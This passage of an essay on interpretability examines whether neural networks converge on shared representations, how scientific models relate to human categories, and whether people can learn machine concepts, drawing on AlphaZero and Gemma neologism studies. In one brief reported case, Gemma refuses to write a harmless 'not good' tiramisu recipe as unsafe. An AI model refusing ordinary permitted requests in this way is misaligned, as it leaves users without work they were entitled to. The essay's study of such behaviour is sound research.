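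Other similarity measures also suggested a rise, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size inflates these scores. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange a whole set of inputs. Even unrelated representations get a positive CKA score when their layers are wide relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to report the best score among all pairs of layers. Deeper models have more pairs, and so more chances of a high score. A 24-layer model and a 40-layer model, for example, have 960 pairs between them.

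Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. They repeated the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and set a threshold that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded. If the threshold is 0.3 and the real score is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.29. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly share which items are neighbours but not the distances between items, and they call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

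Koepke and colleagues then tested how close these shared neighbours are. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest make up the nearest 1 percent, so a photograph of a car may have other vehicles as neighbours because the set contains nothing closer. In a larger set, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1 percent instead of the nearest ten. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so fine-grained agreement is possible when models learn from the same kind of data.

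Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. The rise with language ability also levelled off for recent models, at least when Koepke and colleagues measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

The dispute is still open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the studies disagree partly because they test different things. If three inputs are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth in one model, and at distances 1, 4 and 9 in another, their order is the same in both models but the proportions between the distances differ. Neighbour overlap depends only on the order, while CKA is also sensitive to the proportions.

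Shi and colleagues also found that correcting the best score over all layers can itself create a false trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction after correction, so models might be converging in their overall arrangement after all.

They attribute the fall in overlap that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to the finer scale of the comparison. Koepke and colleagues would probably agree, since the overlap stayed stable when they restored the original scale. But they deny that coarse agreement amounts to convergence on one representation.

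*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) offers a third reading, in which models share relations among inputs, even across the whole set, but not distances. Part of its evidence comes from comparing, for each model, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into a tree. According to Shi and colleagues, about 88 percent of the links two models share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the neighbour test.

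Low similarity does not prove that two networks have learned different things either. For a simple network that uses linear steps to compress and rebuild its input, Shi and colleagues prove that two training runs can keep different similarities no matter how much data they receive. The random starting weights determine which of many equivalent encodings each run reaches, which is the gauge freedom that Cain exploited. Penalizing large weights removes the difference in this simple case, but several of Shi and colleagues' predictions failed in more realistic networks.

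*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the shared representation would be. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a deeper difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a pattern of activations occurs for horses and also for cows seen in poor light, it might represent horses and sometimes occur in error, or it might correctly represent "horse or badly lit cow". Correlations between models cannot show which is right, because two models could share both the pattern and the ambiguity. Grue raises the same problem, since two networks could have identical similarities between all the emeralds examined so far and still disagree about the next one.

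### Models of atoms and genes

Scientific models seem a better test, because their data describe atoms, proteins and genes, not scenes that people chose to photograph and write about. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of letters, and others take the positions of its atoms. The representations of these two types were more alike than those of the best-matched vision and language models. Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of the most accurate model.

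Shared training data probably explain part of that trend. The test materials came from a collection that the most accurate model had trained on, so other models trained on it would tend both to predict well and to resemble that model. But Edamadaka and colleagues also saw the trend within families of models, including one whose larger and smaller members had trained on the same data.

They also found that nearly all the materials models performed poorly on molecules very different from their training data, and represented almost the same incomplete information about them. Those representations grouped by architecture, while representations of familiar materials grouped by training data. If we measured only similarity, we might mistake the shared failure for convergence on the truth.

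How similar two scientific models look also depends on how we compare them. Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, examined four models that predict the energies of collections of atoms. They fitted a linear map from each model's activations to each of the others' and measured the reconstruction error, where 0 is perfect and 1 usually means failure. The average error was 0.66, which leaves about 44 percent of the variation unexplained. The error fell to 0.37 when they fitted a separate map for each small neighbourhood, so part of the difference arose because the models' activations are related nonlinearly.

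A model needs only some of its activations to predict energy, and the rest could hold almost anything. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, therefore tested whether the useful information could be translated from one model to another. They compared ORB and UMA, setting aside similarities due to the chemical elements alone. Only about a quarter of each atom's nearest neighbours in embedding space were the same in both models. But when they trained linear probes for nine crystal properties on one model and applied them to the other through a linear map, all nine scores stayed within 0.05 in one direction, and eight stayed within 0.06 in the other.

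For those nine properties, the two models are nearly alternative descriptions of each other, even though most of each atom's neighbours differ between them. Stepurko and Laulainen also cite Li and Walsh, who found that seven models of this type shared a broad chemical organisation but differed in their local neighbourhoods. This pattern is the opposite of what Gröger and colleagues found for pictures and text, though it fits the coarse agreement Koepke and colleagues describe.

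*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) found that two models of gene activity, scGPT and Geneformer, arrange genes in much the same overall shape, despite different training data and architectures. Yet it was nearly impossible to match individual genes between the models using that shape. The paper concludes that the shared shape almost certainly reflects real biology. This is plausible, but both models learned from measurements of gene activity in single cells, so the shape could also reflect how biologists take those measurements.

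### Agreement with human categories

None of these comparisons between networks involves a human category. Networks can resemble one another and still differ from people, as when classifiers with different architectures learn the same non-robust features from photographs. To find out whether their concepts match scientific categories, we have to compare the two directly.

Proteins provide some of the strongest evidence of a match between networks' concepts and scientific categories. Protein language models learn only from amino acid sequences, without being taught any chemistry. According to *AI for Biologists* (2026), their representations nevertheless group amino acids by electric charge and by whether they repel water. The models also recover which amino acids touch when a protein folds, because such pairs tend to mutate together. Because evolution produced these sequences, the match is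 hard to dismiss as a copy of human opinion.

ORB groups atoms almost perfectly by chemical element, a standard example of a natural kind, but it receives each atom's element as an input, so the match is less impressive than it looks. It would be more interesting if a model grouped elements that behave alike. *Multitask learning with semiempirical orbital charges enables sample-efficient MLIPs* (2026) reports a model that placed silver near copper and zinc near cadmium when trained to predict electric charges as well as energies. The charges came from an approximate method that chemists had designed, so the choice of training target helped to produce the human grouping.

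Stepurko and Laulainen give an example of how a human convention can produce a false match. Crystallographers sort crystals into seven systems by symmetry. A probe on UMA's full activations identified the system with a score of 0.897 out of 1. When the researchers rotated the crystals at random, which does not change their symmetry, the score fell to 0.408. The probe had relied on the orientation in which the database stores its crystals. Activations that do not depend on orientation gave a lower score at first, but that score barely fell after rotation.

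Networks may also contain the information behind a scientific category without dividing things into categories. Physicists distinguish metals from insulators by the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry current. In both ORB and UMA, materials with similar band gaps lie near one another but do not form separate groups. A standard clustering method produced groups that matched the human labels hardly better than chance. A researcher who looked for a "metal" cluster would therefore find a mismatch, even though a probe can tell metals from insulators quite well.

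Some human quantities can be read from a network even before training. Probes predicted a crystal's density almost as well from ORB and UMA with random weights as from the trained models, because the input and architecture already supply most of what a probe needs. Training improved the score for the band gap by 0.27 to 0.30. This gain is better evidence that a network has found something, because we can separate it from what researchers built in.

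### Is it the world, or what people recorded?

The models may agree simply because their training data reflects human perception and interests. People photograph and write about what they find worth recording. Cameras capture roughly the colours that human eyes see, and writers describe objects at a human scale. Models trained on such data would resemble one another even if the world favoured no set of categories. Larger and more varied collections would not remove the problem, since people would still choose the instruments and decide what to measure.

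Architecture could contribute too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, while trained ones had 0.612. It concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared architecture and shared data, not from a common model of reality. The 0.864 weakens the case for convergence because it shows that models can be similar before they learn anything. But the comparison cannot show that the similarity in trained models is left over from the start, because training might have destroyed the original similarity and created a new one.

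Moving to scientific data answers only part of the objection. Many models of materials learn from data calculated with density functional theory, an approximate way to solve the equations of quantum mechanics. Stepurko and Laulainen note that the version used to calculate their band gaps underestimates them by roughly 30 to 50 percent, and that their probes reproduce this error. Two models trained on data from the same approximation could therefore converge on its mistakes. Protein sequences are less vulnerable because biologists choose which proteins to sequence but not the sequences themselves.

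A defender of convergence can also reply that human data are not arbitrary. People photograph dogs partly because dogs exist, and Boyd would add that dogs form a real cluster of properties. Shared data and real structure can both help explain convergence. To separate their effects, researchers could train networks on different tasks, using records from instruments with little in common, such as sonar and infrared cameras. Categories that appeared in all the networks would be good candidates for natural kinds in Franklin-Hall's sense.

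Two further arguments against a single set of categories come from physics. The first concerns coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few large-scale quantities and ignoring the rest. The choice of quantities can depend on what we are able to do. The physicist E. T. Jaynes imagined two kinds of argon that nobody can tell apart until someone discovers a substance that dissolves only one of them. This complicates Wentworth's example of natural latent variables, a gas whose energy, volume and number of particles sum up what most distant observers need to know.

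Suppose a partition separates one mole of each kind, at the same temperature and pressure. Chemists who do not know that the kinds differ say that removing the partition leaves the entropy unchanged, while those who do know say that it rises by 2*R* ln 2, about 11.5 joules per kelvin, where *R* is the gas constant. Both groups correctly predict every experiment that the first group can perform. The second group can also use the new substance to extract work as the gases mix, which is impossible according to the first group's description.

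This is a good argument against the idea that a gas has one correct list of large-scale quantities. But once we state which experiments are possible, whether a description is adequate for them is a matter of fact, not opinion. Both groups of chemists also need temperature and pressure, so their lists overlap even though their abilities differ.

The second argument is that physical theories apply at different scales and do not always join smoothly. Ray theory predicts infinite brightness at the edge of a rainbow, while wave theory predicts finite brightness and faint extra bands beside the main bow. As the wavelength shrinks towards zero, the peak brightness in wave theory grows without limit instead of settling at a value that ray theory can describe. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that explaining such cases requires concepts from both theories. A network trained on data from one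 scale may therefore not learn the categories that work at another, and more data might give it a patchwork of categories instead of a single set.

Physics also contains evidence on the other side. Near their critical points, where the difference between liquid and vapour disappears or a material loses its magnetism, many fluids and certain magnets obey the same mathematical laws despite their different ingredients. Physicists derive these laws by averaging over small-scale details, and many ways of averaging lead to the same laws. The categories that describe such behaviour are specific to one scale, but they do not depend much on the observer. A network trained on data from many scales might therefore need several sets of categories, as physicists do, and each set could still reflect something real.

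## Whether people can learn a network's unfamiliar concepts

Scientists could learn from a network that picks up a real pattern before they do, provided that people can learn the pattern. It may only lack a name, it may take great effort to learn, or it may be impossible for anyone to learn. A missing name is a small obstacle, since English speakers could enjoy a rival's bad luck long before they borrowed the German word "Schadenfreude". Other concepts take practice, as when a radiologist learns to spot a suspicious shadow by studying thousands of scans with known diagnoses. Only a concept that no one can learn would set a firm limit on what interpretability can explain.

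People's grasp of a concept also depends on the aids they are allowed. Hardly anyone can multiply two 20-digit numbers mentally, but most adults could do it with paper and enough time. By Freiesleben's definition, a network's concept becomes a human one as soon as one person can use it and communicate about it.

### Could a concept be untranslatable?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can make no sense of a set of concepts wholly unlike our own. The argument goes roughly as follows:

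1. Concepts go with languages, so two sets of concepts are wholly different only if we can't translate any of one language into the other.
2. To express concepts at all, the other language must describe the world, and much of what its speakers say must be true. A wholly alien set of concepts would therefore be one whose sentences are largely true but untranslatable.
3. We understand truth in another language through translation. We know what it takes for "Schnee ist weiß" to be true because we can translate it as "snow is white".
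4. We therefore have no grasp of what "largely true but untranslatable" would mean.

The argument is much weaker against partial failures, where we can translate all but a few words of a language. Davidson points out that in these cases we can't always tell a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. Suppose a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl. The two boats differ mainly in where the rear mast stands, so the friend may have misjudged the mast's position or may use "yawl" for both kinds of boat. To decide which, we have to assume that the friend is right about most other things, which requires a lot of common ground but not complete agreement.

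Networks' concepts seem to match human ones only in part. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations.

Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson's argument in 1986 by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not translate adult science into their own terms, and anyone among them who used Davidson's argument would wrongly conclude that there was nothing to translate. With networks, we also have evidence that does not depend on translation. AlphaZero beats strong players, so something in it tracks good positions, whether or not we can say what. Davidson could reply that winning does not show that a program has concepts. That may be right, but the program could still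 contain something useful that we cannot yet state.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think some AI systems plausibly have contents that people do not or cannot express. Their book *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) starts from externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on its history and surroundings. People in 1700 meant H₂O by "water" without knowing any chemistry, because that was the liquid they drank and washed in. A network's states have a very different history from human thoughts, so they may be about different things. For example, a bank's staff might read a network's score as a borrower's risk of default, though training may instead have tied the score to some unnamed property that usually went with default in the bank's records.

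This makes it plausible that networks have contents nobody has expressed. It does not show that people couldn't learn them, since we can't infer the limits of human minds from a network's history. People who used the word "water" without knowing any chemistry, for example, could still have learned chemistry.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a concept alien if it affects what a network does but people cannot understand it, even with effort and a good translation. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that such concepts matter little. In the strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system such as a generalising network, given plenty of time, concise explanations and memory aids. In the weak version, they can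 understand most of it. Both versions cover only systems within some "explanatory complexity class", whose definition Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave to later work.

They argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on the weak version, because its purpose is to explain networks to people. If the weak version is false, they think researchers should consider changing direction. I think they are right about explanation but not about every use of interpretability. A researcher could identify an alien feature by its effects, monitor it and switch it off without understanding it, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked.

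Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle with a fact about computers, but don't argue that it is true. Any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs, and perhaps, as the physicist David Deutsch has suggested, any mind above a certain level can understand any other. The comparison seems weak to me, because running a program is different from understanding it. Someone with pencil and paper could carry out the arithmetic of a network with 110 million parameters, taking about three and a half years per word at one multiplication per second, and might still have no idea why the network chose that word.

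Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of explanation offers a better reason for optimism. They hold that understanding something requires a compressed account of it, such as an equation and a starting state in place of a long record of a pendulum's positions. A network that succeeds on new data must have found regularities, so its behaviour should be compressible too. But they also point out that compressing something doesn't always make it easier to understand, as with a zip file.

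The principle would be undermined if even the simplest accurate account of some important behaviour were too complicated for anyone to understand, even with aids. This would be hard to establish, because a failed lesson may only reflect bad teaching, and no general method can find the shortest description of something. A defender could also say that the network falls outside the complexity class, which is undefined. Still, if expert learners repeatedly failed under many teaching methods, that would be good evidence against the principle. Even if the weak version is true, it gives no more assurance that a model will never lie than an incomplete list of the model's features does.

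### How researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to teach people a network's concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector, a list of weights for the activations in one layer. The weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly a position shows the concept.

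AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it rated best with worse ones it had considered, including some that branched off only after a few moves. They required that, at every step, the weighted sum be at least as high along the best continuation as along the others. If AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the requirement. Of the vectors that met all the conditions, they chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size.

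For example, suppose a layer has two units, and the best continuation differs from a worse one by (1, 3) at the first step and (1, −3) at the second. The smallest weights that make the best continuation's weighted sum at least 1 higher at both steps are (1, 0). The second unit gets zero weight because its differences, though larger, have opposite signs.

The researchers then filtered the vectors for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they found positions that fitted each vector and used AlphaZero's play in them to train another AI agent that did not know the concept. They kept the vector if the agent got better at such positions. To test novelty, they compared AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games with those on positions from grandmasters' games. In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions. The researchers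 kept vectors that contained information found only in AlphaZero's games.

According to the preprint *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), the teachability filter removed 97.6 percent of the vectors, and the novelty filter removed 27.1 percent of the rest. About 17 or 18 vectors in every thousand passed both filters.

The novelty filter may let through familiar concepts, because grandmasters may know a pattern but choose not to play it. The teachability filter would have removed any alien concept too difficult for the other AI agent, along with the meaningless vectors, so the study can't show whether grandmasters could learn such concepts.

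### What four grandmasters learned

The players were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of chess. They first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. Their scores measured how often they found AlphaZero's moves.

In one of the published examples, White has a strong attack near Black's king, and most players would continue it by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The retreat gives Black time to defend, but the researchers say it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

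The preprint gives these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Smallest number of puzzles that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, out of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, out of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, out of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, out of 16 |

If the numbers in the last column are right, the four players' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would improve by chance one time in 16.

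Schut and colleagues call their study small and preliminary and the result a proof of concept. Their preprint describes no control group, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from practice, easier puzzles in the second test, or an unlucky start for the player who scored zero. They also discuss one concept that the players learned and one that they didn't.

The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. The researchers observe that the discovered concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. They guess that people have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero formed its own. If so, the grandmasters were learning when to apply ideas they already had, which is easier than learning one with no human counterpart.

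### New words for people and models

Chess players could learn from examples because they already knew the game well. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and models will generally need new words. They see interpretability as a problem of communication between people and models, whose concepts differ.

They think new words have several advantages. A word is quicker to use than a paragraph of description, and we can combine it with other words. It can't be too specific, because people need to reuse it in many situations, or too vague, because it has to convey something. A new word also makes readers less likely to assume that a network's concept is a familiar one. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have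 made readers more likely to ask how the unit's behaviour differs from what people call sentiment.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that it may always be possible to describe a model's concepts in ordinary English, but they think the descriptions would be too long and clumsy for regular use. They expect the gap between models' concepts and ours to widen, rather than close, once models surpass people. They also acknowledge that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it, so people given a new word would still have to learn the concept.

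One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers put the new word into ordinary requests, pair each request with a preferred response and a rejected one, and adjust only the new word's embedding until the model favours the preferred responses. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

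In one test, the researchers taught a Gemma model a word for variety and then asked it to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including the right number, compared with 69 percent for ten random guesses. Using the word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

Another test went in the opposite direction, from model to people. The researchers trained a word on the responses that Gemma rated highest and lowest. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, but refused to write an extremely "not good" one on the grounds that it might be unsafe. This fits its ratings, since refusals were often among the responses it rated lowest. But the effect was modest, with Gemma rating the "good" responses 3.8 out of 5 on average and the "not good" ones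 3.2.

### What a model's own descriptions reveal

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple concepts and asked a newer Gemma model to explain each new word. A stronger model turned its answers into a written instruction. The researchers then replaced the new word with this instruction to see whether it had the same effect. They measured how much of the gap each one closed between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples:

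| Concept | New word | Description based on Gemma's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% |

Single words worked less well. The best synonym Gemma generated for each new word closed 39 percent of the gap on average. Some synonyms were strange, such as "lack", which Gemma once generated for the word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's responses shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

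Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, one that models share but people do not. However, they report no test with human participants, so their evidence about people seems to be their own surprise. A person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing.

The seven concepts are also all human ones, so the experiment does not show that anyone can learn an unfamiliar concept this way. It comes closest with a word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model assigns higher probability. Gemma produced such responses 67 percent of the time when given the word and 28 percent of the time when given a few examples instead. But nobody tried to teach people what these responses have in common.

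New words seem to work best, at least for models, when the learner already has the concept. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained one new word to stand for the Eiffel Tower and another to stand for an invented tower in Montevideo. The first word brought out what the model had already learned about the Eiffel Tower. The second conveyed the general idea of a famous tower in Uruguay, but the model made up many of the details. A person who learns a word for a network's concept might similarly understand its general theme and fill in the rest from familiar ideas.

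### Did the pupil learn the concept or a substitute?

A child might think that a prime number is any whole number above 1 that isn't the product of two numbers from 2 to 12. This rule works for every number up to 25, so the child would get full marks on a test that stopped there. But the rule wrongly counts 26 as prime, because 26 is 2 × 13.

The grandmasters may have learned a substitute too, since their scores are evidence only about the moves they chose. In the position with the queen's retreat, a player could find the right move by using AlphaZero's concept or a human rule such as "regroup before attacking". A player could also have noticed that the obvious attack is usually wrong in these puzzles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish behaviourally faithful explanations, which give the same outputs as the network, from explanatorily faithful ones, whose intermediate steps also match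 the network's.

The wrong-answers result shows that a description can pass a test while describing a different concept. Researchers trained the new word on incorrect answers, but its description was an instruction for Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters, or to refuse to engage. It scored 127 percent because gibberish is less correct than an ordinary mistake. Someone who learned the concept from this description would have learned the wrong thing.

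A control group could rule out some other explanations for the players' improvement. Other players of similar strength could study AlphaZero's solutions to positions selected with a random vector. If they improved as much as the original group on the original puzzles, the original lessons probably taught AlphaZero's general style rather than a particular concept.

Researchers could also choose puzzles where the concept and a suspected substitute lead to different moves. If the two agreed in 90 percent of positions, an ordinary set of 20 puzzles would contain only about two where they differed, and a player who relied on the substitute could still score 90 percent. Using only puzzles where they differ would make it easy to distinguish players who use the concept from those who use the substitute. Researchers would need to identify the substitute first, though they could ask players to write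 down the rule they are using.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes a more direct test, in which a person tries to predict a machine concept's value in new cases. In chess, players could rank positions by how strongly each one shows the concept, and researchers could compare the ranking with the vector's scores. A hint about which moves to distrust would be little help in ranking the positions. Players could also predict how AlphaZero's choice of move would change if researchers strengthened the vector inside it. If AlphaZero's play didn't change at all, the vector might be at fault, because the extraction method assumes that concepts are stored linearly and may not have found one that AlphaZero uses.

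The same paper describes a hypothetical language model that tutors a chess player by introducing a concept under a name such as "super_chess_37" and setting puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. This could make difficult concepts easier to learn, but a tutor that adapts to the player may end up teaching a simpler idea instead. The final test should therefore use scores taken from the network's activations rather than the tutor's assessment of the player.

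No finite set of tests can rule out every substitute for the concept being taught, as the grue example shows. Teachers have the same problem with human pupils, but they accept that a child understands prime numbers after enough well-chosen questions. We can likewise test someone learning a network's concept across a chosen range of cases and interventions. A substitute that passes may involve different steps from the network's, but it will support the same predictions within that range.
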